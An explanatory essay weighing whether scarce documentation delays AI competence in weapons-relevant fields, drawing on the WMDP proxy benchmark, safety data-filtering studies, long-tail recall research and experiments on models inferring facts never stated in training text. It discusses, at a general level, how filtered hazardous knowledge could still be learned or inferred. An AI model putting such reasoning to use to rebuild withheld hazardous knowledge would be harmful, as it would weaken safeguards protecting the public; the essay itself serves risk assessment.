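# Does scarce online documentation delay AI competence in hazardous technical fields?

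## Hazardous expertise and how much of it is online

Large language models are computer programs that learn mostly from text. A developer trains a model to predict an enormous amount of writing, and the model can then answer questions on subjects that nobody set out to teach it. That writing ranges "from financial models to fanfiction", according to *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

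Far more web pages explain how to sort a list in Python than how to run a particular kind of industrial plant, and the people who know how to run one may have good reasons to keep quiet. If models learn from text, do they learn the least documented subjects last?

Whether scarce documentation delays AI competence matters much more in hazardous fields than in most subjects. These fields are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and offensive cyber operations, where technical expertise could help someone cause mass harm. People often assume that weapons experts have written little down, or little that outsiders can read. If this scarcity holds models back, dangerous capabilities should arrive later than general ones, giving developers and governments some warning. If it doesn't, a model that has become good at ordinary chemistry or biology may also have become good at the dangerous parts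 without anyone intending it.

### What models read, and how researchers test them

Training has two parts. In pretraining, by far the larger part, the model learns to predict each next piece of text in a vast collection called the corpus. In post-training, the developer trains it further using selected examples, people's ratings of its answers, or tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that either runs or fails.

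Commercial developers say little about their training data, so the clearest evidence comes from open research. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the models in *Deep Ignorance* on about 410 million English web documents, some 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and then on another 50 billion tokens. Half of this second stage was more web pages, 23% was academic papers, and nearly all the rest was instruction examples, Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites. The researchers raised the share of science on purpose, partly because they wanted a model that would do well on biology questions. Because developers choose these proportions, a subject that is scarce on the web can be much less scarce in a model's training data.

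Testing what a model knows about weapons is awkward because a set of real weapons questions would itself be dangerous. Researchers instead use proxy benchmarks, which test related knowledge that is not itself dangerous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one that many later studies use. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants wrote its multiple-choice questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. The first release had 4,157 questions, and the version in the conference proceedings has 3,668. Of these, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) counts 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity.

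WMDP sorts knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is textbook material, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is, and the highest is what an attacker would need in order to act. The questions come from the middle level. Their writers looked for knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of something hazardous. Experts then removed whatever they considered sensitive. Two additional specialists checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls.

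That process also left 122 biology questions that the team had judged too sensitive to publish. Li and colleagues tested two openly available models on them, and both did about as well as on the public questions. The team concluded that WMDP is a reasonable stand-in for more hazardous knowledge. The result also has some bearing on scarcity, because an expert's judgement that a fact is sensitive does not seem to imply that models haven't learned it.

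A low score is fairly informative, since a model that cannot answer the background questions probably cannot help with much beyond them. The designers point out that a model may know all the pieces and still lack the reasoning to put them in order, so a high score is less informative.

Some WMDP questions are also easy to guess without the relevant knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They also showed three models the answer options without the questions, and all three picked the correct answer on 405 of the 1,273 items (about 32%). One of the team's own models scored 53% on the full set, but 73% on these guessable items and 43% on the others. Differences between models' WMDP scores may therefore partly reflect test-taking skill.

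Developers still use WMDP. Krishna and colleagues reported that Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, scored 84% in biology and 66% in chemistry. SpaceXAI's 2026 *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also has a section on WMDP.

### Four reasons why expertise may be missing

"Scarce documentation" covers at least four situations, and a model would have to overcome each in a different way.

Some expertise is rare, meaning that it is public but few documents contain it. An example is a technique that a handful of specialists use and that two of them once described in a journal article. A model's training data may well include that article, but only once among several hundred million other documents. Whether that is enough to learn the technique depends on the model. A larger model might learn more from the same article, as might one whose developer gave journals more weight in training.

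Other expertise is withheld because governments classify it or companies keep it as a trade secret. Collecting more web text does not supply it directly. A model could get it only through a leak or by working it out from legitimate writing on adjacent subjects. Safety researchers also withhold a little material. The WMDP team kept back 122 questions, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the documents that their filters had picked out.

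Some expertise has never been written down, and this is usually called tacit knowledge. Anthropic gives as examples the subtle visual cues a chemist uses to judge how far a reaction has gone, and the parts of a laboratory procedure that people pass on by word of mouth.

Finally, the developer may have removed the text before pretraining, a practice called data filtering. The documents still exist, so a model that can search the web may read them later. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 summary of the O'Brien study for general readers by the research group EleutherAI, observed that some developers report filtering for safety but that none describe their method, the amount they remove or the measured effect. An outsider can therefore rarely tell whether a commercial model lacks knowledge of a hazardous subject because the material was never written down or because the company removed it from the training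 data.

Most hazardous fields have several of these problems at once, in different mixtures, and the mixture affects what a test can measure. The WMDP team used PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, to collect the papers from which it generated biology questions, so the biology part samples published work. A model could score 100% on it and know nothing that governments withhold or that technicians learn through practice. High scores are therefore good evidence that rarity has not stopped a model from learning the published background, but hardly any evidence about the effects of secrecy or tacit knowledge.

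Some public text on hazardous subjects is also wrong. Anthropic describes the internet as "cluttered with contradictory and misleading information", and gives this as one reason why a capable model might help a would-be weapons maker more than a search engine does. The company offers no measurement, and the claim supports its argument, but as a general description it is hard to doubt. People spread rumours, fiction and confident errors about weapons, as they do about most subjects that few can check. A count of pages on a hazardous topic will therefore overstate how much a person or a model could learn from them.

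It is unclear how much incorrect text harms a model's knowledge, and one experiment suggests that it doesn't always do harm. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to rewrite thousands of biology papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in the other. They expected training on these papers to lower biology scores, but it didn't do so to any useful extent. Fine-tuning (a further short round of training) on the false papers often raised the scores of models that had never seen the true ones. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better on a multiple-choice test. They also doubt that papers altered one at a time teach a model a coherent false belief. The higher scores may therefore reflect test performance more than knowledge of biology. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every bad document cancels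 out a good one.

### How the fields differ

Software security is the best documented of the hazardous fields. Programmers publish their code, a great deal of discussion of how it breaks, and manuals for the tools that test it. The WMDP team could crawl GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, for text related to its cybersecurity questions. Li and colleagues also report that experts worried mainly about sensitive questions in biology and chemistry, so only those two parts got the extra round of checking. Know-how in software security also tends to be built into public tools. Writing a new attack can take great skill, but people with much less skill can run it once somebody has packaged it.

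The public record of software security cannot include flaws that nobody has found yet or that their finders are keeping secret. Discovering one in a valuable target may take years. Reading about attacks is also different from being able to carry them out. Krishna and colleagues found that Nova Premier answered security questions better than Amazon's previous model but solved no more of forty practice exercises, in which the solver has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. Amazon's safety filters cut some of the attempts short, so the result reflects both inability and refusal, and it covers only one model from 2025. It still suggests that plentiful text gives a model knowledge sooner than skill.

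Biology has a vast open literature because doctors and vaccine makers need to know how pathogens behave. Only a small part of it deals with weapons as such, but that part is not clearly separate from the rest. WMDP's biology questions include a section on viral vectors, the modified viruses that gene therapy uses to carry genes into a patient's cells, because its designers saw potential for misuse in this otherwise beneficial research. A model can train on plenty of such related material, regardless of how much weapons material is online.

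The WMDP team's paper counts don't measure that contrast. The team collected 24,453 papers on the subjects behind its biology questions and 66,360 on biology in general, but it selected them for an experiment and didn't intend them as a census. The ratio between the two counts therefore doesn't show how much hazardous biology has been published worldwide.

Chemistry, like biology, has a huge public literature, along with a great deal of industrial practice that companies keep to themselves. The line between hazardous and ordinary knowledge is, if anything, blurrier than in biology. Li and colleagues found that questions within a single topic, such as synthesis, varied widely in how hazardous they were. They tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from models but did not try this for chemistry, because they were unsure that the gain in safety would justify the damage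 to the models' general abilities. That decision is indirect evidence, but it suggests that dangerous and ordinary chemistry have much in common. Some of the difficulty in this field has little to do with text, because an attacker would have to work without the usual suppliers or a properly equipped laboratory.

Nuclear weapons design is the extreme case. Governments keep it secret by law, while universities openly teach the surrounding physics and engineering. This makes it a good field for testing whether withholding text keeps models from gaining expertise, but published tests tend to skip it. WMDP has no nuclear part. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from the company that now publishes as SpaceXAI, reports expert-level biology and strong chemistry capabilities but says the company did not evaluate radiological or nuclear ones. The card rates the risk of malicious use as generally low,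 given strong international arrangements against proliferation. That may be right, but those arrangements are obstacles outside the model and don't show how much nuclear expertise it has.

This ranking of fields can't be checked by comparing scores between parts of WMDP, because the parts are not equally hard. In 2024 Li and colleagues measured Yi-34B, then among the strongest openly available models, at 76% on the biology questions and 46% on the cybersecurity ones. Those scores seem to contradict the ranking, since software security has plenty of text online. But many of the cybersecurity questions ask the model to interpret machine-level code or raw network data, which takes reasoning as well as recall. Nova Premier's 84% in biology and 66% in chemistry likewise can't show which of those fields suffers more from thin documentation.

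### How much of a corpus is hazardous text?

One published study comes close to measuring the share of hazardous text online, but only for biology. O'Brien and colleagues ran a keyword filter over 410 million web documents, and it flagged 8.42% of them. A stricter version with a second stage flagged 0.94%. The two filters had the same target, so the ninefold difference suggests that neither figure is the share of hazardous text.

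To build the keyword filter, the researchers took 15,231 of the papers associated with WMDP's biology questions and had a language model extract scientific terms that ordinary text would seldom contain. After some pruning, 6,178 terms remained. The filter flags any document that contains two or more of them. Some of the terms are specialised, but the sample the researchers printed also includes "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "firefly luciferase", a protein that laboratories use because it glows. A patient leaflet or a student's lecture notes could easily contain two such terms.

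In the stricter version, documents flagged by the keyword filter go to a classifier, a small model that the team trained on labelled examples to judge a document's overall subject. The classifier gives each document a probability, and the filter removes those above a chosen threshold. The 0.94% figure comes from a threshold of 0.5. For its main experiments, the team used a much lower threshold, about 0.01, because it preferred removing too much to removing too little.

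At that lower setting, the filter removed some documents that have little to do with biology. The researchers printed a few random examples of what it removed from the final, science-heavy stage of training. These include a news item on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting code from being copied, as well as biology papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis.

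The team says its filters probably raise many false alarms. It did not measure their accuracy on the corpus itself, because labelling enough documents would have been a huge job. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the keyword filter caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. About a third of that test set consisted of target documents. They must be far rarer on the open web, and false alarms tend to make up a larger share of flagged documents when targets are rare.

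The filter targets documents that resemble the papers behind a benchmark. The benchmark's questions approximate hazardous knowledge but, its designers hope, don't include any. The percentages therefore measure how much text shares vocabulary or subject matter with research on topics such as viruses and immunity. They are probably best read as a loose upper limit on the share of a web corpus that bears closely on biological hazards. The share that deals directly with weapons must be much smaller, and the study does not estimate it.

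Less than 1% of 410 million documents is still nearly 4 million. Whether documents are too scarce for a model to learn from depends partly on their absolute number and on how many separate documents the model needs to learn a fact, so a percentage from any filter cannot settle the question.

### Two senses of delay

To say that scarce text delays competence can mean two things, and discussions of the subject slide easily from one to the other.

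"Delay" can mean that models become competent in a hazardous field later than they would have if text on it had been plentiful. This is the delay from scarcity, which compares the actual world with a hypothetical one. "Delay" can also mean that models become competent in the hazardous field later than they reach a comparable level in general skills, such as coding or university science. This is the lag, the time between two actual dates. A forecaster who has watched general scores climb wants to know the lag to estimate how long it will be before models become competent in the hazardous field.

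Suppose that models reach expert level on a broad range of general tests in month 24 of some period. Suppose also that a hazardous subject consists largely of facts, which models learn easily, so that with plentiful text they would have mastered it by month 12. Because text is scarce, they master it in month 24 instead. Scarcity has delayed mastery by a year, yet the lag between general competence and competence in the hazardous subject is zero. Someone who had heard that documentation was scarce, and had counted on a year's warning after the general milestone, would get none.

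AI competence in a field can also lag when scarce documentation causes no delay. Suppose a subject is fully documented but demands long chains of careful work, and models reach expert level in month 36. If more text would not have brought that date forward, the lag is a year and the delay from scarcity is zero. Practical hacking may have been such a case for a time, with its plentiful text and difficult exercises.

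The two are connected by simple arithmetic:

lag = delay from scarcity + the lag that would exist even with plentiful text

The last term can be negative. In the example of the easily remembered subject, it is minus twelve months, which cancels the delay exactly. So nobody can infer a lag from scarcity alone, or conclude from an observed lag that missing text is the cause.

The delay from scarcity and the lag also require different evidence. Measuring the delay requires two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues did roughly this by training models of the same design, on the same number of tokens, with and without the flagged documents. Measuring the lag requires dated test results in both areas and a way to decide which scores are comparable. Comparing scores is hard because 84% on WMDP's biology questions has no natural equivalent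 on a mathematics exam. The usual solution is to compare each score with the performance of human experts, but the result depends heavily on which experts are tested and how much time they get.

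## The case that scarce text delays competence

Language models remember common facts better than rare ones. The view that scarce text delays competence builds on this, and with its premises written out it runs as follows:

1. A model can recall a fact only if the fact appears often enough in its training text, and larger models need fewer appearances.
2. The particulars that separate hazardous work from ordinary science appear seldom.
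3. Nobody can do hazardous work without many of those particulars.
4. General skills, such as coding and university science, depend on material that appears often.

Therefore, other things being equal, models become competent in hazardous fields later than in general skills, and only at larger sizes.

The argument that scarce text delays competence depends on two claims. The first, that models better recall facts that appear more often in their training text, is well supported and is the subject of most of the relevant research. The second, that hazardous work depends on details that rarely appear in that text, is much less certain.

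### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) supplied the standard evidence for the link in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They estimated how many documents in a corpus could have taught a model the answer to a given trivia question. They couldn't read the documents themselves, so they used entity linking software, which spots the people, places and things a text mentions and matches each to a database entry. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The method is rough. Of 300 matched documents they checked by hand, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

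Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in the training data, meaning documents that contained both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (values set during training), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. When fewer than five documents were relevant, the number of documents about the subject alone no longer predicted whether a model would answer correctly. Similarly, a hazardous subject could be well known while its details are almost absent from the training data.

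Questions about rarely documented facts don't seem to be inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested people who had the background text, and those people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

The team also ran a more direct test. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web corpus, grouped questions by how many relevant documents the corpus contained, and sampled 100 questions from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to the sampled questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but barely changed on those that had few, because the original model had mostly failed those too. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for a little of the drop.

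Larger models did better on rare questions, but the gains were slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. The researchers extended this trend and estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times the size of BLOOM-176B. The estimate varied with the test and the model family, and the paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, 10^15, as an example of the scale required. Such a long extrapolation is a very weak forecast, but it gave readers in 2023 good reason to doubt that modest growth in model size would close the gap.

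They also didn't expect more web text to help much. Ranking the trivia questions by number of relevant documents gave nearly the same order in all five collections they studied, so a fact that is rare in one tends to be rare in the others.

### Rare facts in newer models

Models have grown much larger since then, and the gap has narrowed but not closed. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that scaling has raised average performance, but failures persist on infrequent and specialised knowledge. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of correct recall in the open model OLMo. The relationship grew stronger during training.

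Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used software to check whether the references were real. Scores rose with model size and the number of papers on the topic. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million papers, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32. The researchers estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the school topic. The comparison is a little unfair because a model can pick ten famous papers from more than a million on climate change but has hardly any to choose from on rural dropout.

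Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. On the sixth level, GPT-5 answered 44% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 67%. On the seventh, the best models answered only 22% to 28% correctly, and some of those answers were guesses. Li assigned questions to levels partly by which reference models could answer them, so lower scores at higher levels are expected.

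His comparison over time is more useful. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer ones recalled barely more facts than older ones of the same size. But scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that rewards reasoning, rose by about two percentage points a month at a given size. Developers have evidently found ways to make a model of a given size reason better, but not to make it store more arbitrary facts. If competence in hazardous fields depends on such facts, it would lag behind reasoning ability.

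Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, complicate the idea that rare facts are missing from models. They tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage leading up to a fact and asked it to supply the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, using different wordings and both directions, such as which band first played at a club and where that band first played.

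Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting the model reason before answering cut the gap in recall from about 21 points to 12.5.

If the same holds for technical literature, overcoming rarity doesn't always require a larger model. Better post-training or more time to reason could bring out facts the model already holds. But even the obscure facts in this test came from Wikipedia, which developers probably give extra weight in training. Many hazardous technical details must be rarer than anything in the test.

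Models can also score low because they decline to answer. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes a recall test of 1,000 questions. Given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Adding an instruction to guess cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%. Since developers train models to decline hazardous requests, a tester in these fields could easily mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

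### A threshold instead of a slope

Average scores over many questions rise smoothly, but a model may learn any single fact in a more all-or-nothing way. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of more than a million people into real web text. When biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, a model with 410 million parameters remembered almost none of them. At 40%, it remembered about 80% of them. More training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still remembered almost none.

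The proposed explanation is that facts compete for a model's limited capacity. Training tends to use that capacity where it most improves prediction. If a fact makes up a fraction f of the training text, storing one more bit about facts like it reduces the model's average error in proportion to f.

The model could instead use that bit to predict ordinary web text. If M is the model's size, its error on web text falls towards a floor roughly as 1/M^α, where α is a number that researchers estimate from experiments. The benefit of a little extra capacity therefore falls as 1/M^(α+1), since a larger model has already picked up the most useful patterns. The fact becomes worth storing once f exceeds that benefit, which gives a threshold:

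f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the error on web text, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. They then made some biographies appear more often than others and found, for each model size, the approximate frequency below which recall dropped under 80%. The exponent fitted to these thresholds was 1.152.

That is enough to estimate roughly how much larger a model must be to learn a rarer fact. Suppose two facts are alike except that one is ten times rarer, and a model is just large enough to learn the more common one. A model k times larger has a threshold k^1.152 times lower, so learning the rarer fact requires k^1.152 = 10, which makes k about 7.4. With the theoretical exponent, k is about 6. A fact 100 times rarer would require a model about 54 times larger, using the fitted exponent. If the largest models tripled in size every year (a rate chosen only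 for illustration), they would learn the tenfold rarer fact a little under two years after the more common one.

The 7.4 figure comes from tidy invented data, and real facts are messier. Gu and colleagues also looked at Wikipedia facts in three families of open models. The popularity a fact needed for a model to know it generally fell as the models grew, but at a different rate in each family. The curve that Smith and colleagues fitted implies a much smaller effect, with a topic that has a tenth as many papers needing a model only about twice as large for the same score. The two figures measure different things, because an extra paper on a topic mostly adds new facts rather than repeating old ones. Even so, the exact number doesn't deserve much weight.

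In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of factual information each model stored. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one when each fact appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more factual information than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. A leading model therefore has ample capacity for a few thousand hazardous facts, and the difficulty is that other text competes for that capacity.

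Allen-Zhu and Li measured this competition by adding seven parts of junk text to each part of useful text. The models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 with 100 exposures to each useful fact, by a factor of 3 with 300 exposures, and by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000. Repetition made up for most of the harm in these tests, but it did almost nothing for the smallest models that Gu and colleagues trained at a 20% share. One possible reason is that a very small model can always learn more from real web text.

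Developers can also get a fact over the threshold without a larger model. Allen-Zhu and Li found that putting a label in front of useful text, similar to the name of its source website, cut the twentyfold loss to twofold. Gu and colleagues condensed the main facts in real Wikipedia biographies to a few words each and added these to the training data, keeping the overall share of biographies fixed. With enough of them, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. Giving scientific papers more weight in the training data also raises the frequency of every fact in them, including hazardous ones.

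### From facts to skills

Most of these experiments test recall of trivia, birthdays, founding years and references. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general principles, so it must have stored the date to answer reliably. Kandpal and colleagues left open whether their result holds for other kinds of task. The main objection to the scarcity view is that a model can assemble a skill from common parts, unlike an arbitrary fact.

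*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) offers some support for the objection. The study estimated which documents, in a sample of 2.5 billion tokens of training text, had most influenced particular answers from two models. For factual questions, the models relied on largely different documents for each question, and the most influential ones often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, the same documents tended to matter across many problems of one type, and they often demonstrated a method in formulae or code. A model that learns this way doesn't need to have seen a particular problem, as long as enough documents show how to solve similar ones.

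The method itself still has to appear often enough in the training text. Gu and colleagues took a corpus of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of how to calculate the slope of a line. As they varied the model's size and the share of mathematical text, the ability appeared as suddenly as memory for biographies had. So a model that assembles a skill from parts still needs frequent text about those parts, even if it doesn't need frequent text about the whole task. It might manage a rare task without reading anything about it if every procedure involved is common, but it will still have a gap if one of them is rare.

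Many technical facts follow at least roughly from others, so someone who knows the theory can calculate a value they have never read. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) makes a related suggestion, that a model's ability to go beyond its data depends partly on whether the missing region has a structure the model can learn. Other technical facts, such as a setting found by trial and error that no theory would have predicted, are more like birthdays, which can't be worked out from other facts.

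This makes the improvement in reasoning that Bojie Li measured hard to interpret for hazardous fields. If hazardous work depends on arbitrary details, competence in it will keep lagging behind general reasoning until models grow. If it depends mostly on method, better reasoning brings competence closer without new documents or larger models. None of these studies measured how much hazardous work depends on each, so the claim that it requires many rare details is the weakest premise in the argument.

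### What the view predicts

The lag for facts that are public but rare should shrink as models grow. Consistent with this, Calderon and colleagues found that small models had stored far fewer rare facts than popular ones, while the largest had stored nearly as many rare facts as popular ones.

Withheld and unwritten facts do not appear in the training text, so on this view no increase in size would let a model recall them.

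The lag should also be longest where exact details matter, and shorter where an approximate answer will do or where a model can work by trial and error, as it often can with software. Experiments that filter hazardous text out of a corpus can partly test this, because the filtering should harm recall of specific details more than general understanding.

If learning has thresholds, competence may also appear with little warning. Facts of similar rarity and difficulty would become learnable at about the same model size, though a whole field would probably improve more gradually because its facts vary in rarity. Gu and colleagues caution that a small model's results in a narrow domain may be of little or no use in predicting a larger model's. A small model's near-total ignorance of rare hazardous facts is therefore weak evidence that a larger model won't know them.

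Finally, multiple-choice tests may show progress earlier than other tests. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often pick the right answer from a list when they could not produce it unaided. A model could therefore score well on WMDP before it can supply the same facts unaided.

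## The case that ordinary scientific literature is enough

The opposing view is that hazardous work does not require many rare details. A weapons project, like any large technical project, consists mostly of ordinary tasks, such as planning the work, buying and maintaining equipment, making and purifying materials, running calculations, writing software, and finding out why something has failed. Drug companies, universities and factories do all of this for legitimate reasons and publish a great deal about it. Hardly any of that text mentions weapons, but a model can still learn the skills from it. Anthropic says that models pick up virology and genetic engineering techniques from scientific papers, books and online discussions.

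A few steps will remain that no legitimate researcher has had reason to describe. But the same natural laws apply in weapons and university laboratories, so a reader who understands the surrounding science can often infer what a missing document would have contained, or at least narrow it down to a few possibilities worth trying. If so, the relevant measure is not the number of pages about a hazardous subject but how much of the work is covered by adjacent literature, meaning legitimate text on neighbouring subjects that also bears on the task.

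"Enough" could mean that a model can complete the whole project from ordinary text, or only that scarce documentation delays it very little.

### A project of twenty steps

Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. Eighteen are well documented, and a team using a model succeeds at each of them 95% of the time. The other two are scarcely documented, and the team succeeds at each only half the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one has no bearing on success at another, the chance of completing the project is the product of all 20 rates:

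0.95^18 × 0.5^2 ≈ 0.10

Other rates give other results:

| Success rate at each of the 18 well-documented steps | Success rate at each of the 2 scarce steps | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 21% |
| 1.00 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 82% |

Between the first row and the third, models get better at ordinary work and the project's chance of success doubles, even though nobody has published anything new about the scarcely documented steps. A forecaster who tracked only the supply of hazardous text would miss this increase.

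But the two scarce steps cap the project's chance of success at 25%, even for a team that never fails at ordinary work. Scarcity also lowers the chance of success by more percentage points as models improve. The two scarce steps cut it from 36% to 10% when each ordinary step succeeds 95% of the time, and from 82% to 21% when each succeeds 99% of the time.

The same formula shows how scarcity could delay a dangerous capability. Suppose a government starts to worry once the project has a 20% chance of success. If all 20 steps were well documented, models would reach that point at a success rate of about 92.3% per step. With two steps stuck at 50%, they reach it only when they succeed at each of the other 18 about 98.8% of the time. The delay is the time it takes to cut the failure rate on ordinary steps from 7.7% to 1.2%, roughly a factor of six. If the government worried only at 30%, progress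 on ordinary steps would never be enough, because the two stuck steps cap the project's chance of success at 25%. So scarce text might delay the same project briefly or permanently, depending on how reliable it has to be before it counts as dangerous.

All of this assumes that the steps are independent, and real steps rarely are. Without that assumption, the original rates are compatible with any overall chance of success from zero to 50%. The upper limit is the success rate of the least reliable step, and the chance falls to zero if every attempt fails at least one step.

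Some kinds of dependence between steps make the project more likely to succeed. If both scarce steps require the same piece of understanding, a team will either manage both or fail at both, so the project succeeds about 20% of the time instead of 10%. Retrying can help even more. A team that notices each failure immediately and gets up to three independent tries at every step succeeds about 76% of the time. Those conditions are often realistic for software, where a failed attempt wastes little and is usually easy to detect.

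Other kinds make it harder. A slightly bad result at one step may go unnoticed and ruin a later one. If the model fails because it lacks a fact, extra tries probably won't help, since it will tend to fail the same way each time. A team may not know that a step exists. On the other hand, it may find a route that avoids a scarce step, which the example rules out by fixing the list of steps in advance. The 10% is therefore not a real-world estimate. There is still a cap under most of these changes, but nobody knows how high it is for an actual project.

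### Facts that no document states

The example holds the scarce steps at 50%. People who think ordinary literature is enough expect models to raise that figure by inferring what they haven't read, and some experiments have tested whether models can do this.

A developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from a corpus and still leave hints scattered through harmless documents. With this risk in mind, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested in *Connecting the Dots* whether a model could piece such hints together. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on text that implied a fact without ever stating it.

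In one of their five tasks, the training text gave distances and directions between known cities and a place called only "City 50337", which was Paris. The team did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't just guess a nearby city. When later asked for the hidden city's name, GPT-3.5 was right 56% of the time. It could also often pick the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries. It did both without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing.

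In the other tasks, models saw single flips of biased coins, the inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, the outputs of a hidden mixture of two functions, or whether sums of hidden ones and zeros were odd or even. GPT-3.5 could write most of the simple functions as code after seeing only numbers, though it struggled with more complicated ones. For the hidden ones and zeros, it assigned the correct values an average probability of 80%. Its estimates for the coins weren't very accurate, but in 22 of 24 cases they were good enough to tell whether a model had trained on a coin that landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. It did poorly on the mixture, though better than guessing. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave to both.

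One of the weaker results may matter most for a project with many steps. GPT-3.5 had to combine functions that it had inferred separately. It beat the baseline by only 6% when feeding the output of one function into another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting them. The researchers had even trained it on combinations of other functions, which they did for no other test.

Treutlein and colleagues concluded that 2024 models were unlikely to make safety-relevant inferences of this kind, because such inferences would have to be much more complex. Their training sets were also unusually clean, whereas in a real corpus the relevant hints are scattered among irrelevant documents. But they tested only inference without written reasoning, and a model that can reason at length in writing may be able to work out much more.

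The city task was also easier than many technical problems. Thousands of distances fix a single point on the globe, and GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris, so it only had to attach a new label to a familiar place. Technical facts that follow from theory may be similarly easy to infer, but arbitrary ones, such as settings found by trial and error, probably aren't.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tested facts closer to the arbitrary kind. The researchers fine-tuned models on the identification numbers in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. Knowing some of these numbers helps little in working out others. The models learned to give the right number for only 5.8% of the 379 terms that the researchers left out of training. Most of these were among about 40 terms whose numbers the models could occasionally produce before training,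 and the gain on the rest was negligible.

Models also make false inferences. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and traced both correct and false inferences to the same tendency to associate concepts. The models learned these associations from few examples, whether or not the concepts were causally related. A model that fills a gap in the hazardous literature may therefore give a plausible wrong answer, and its user will have few public sources to check it against. In the 20-step example, this kind of error goes unnoticed and ruins a later step.

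Other follow-ups have found surprisingly broad inferences about behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several by Betley and colleagues. After they trained a model to write insecure code, it could describe its own code as insecure. Training another model to give 19th-century bird names made it act in other contexts as if it lived in that century. Neither model was working out a missing technical fact, so these results support the argument only indirectly. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes the work on self-description, along with that of Treutlein and colleagues, as induction, or finding a pattern that many observations share.

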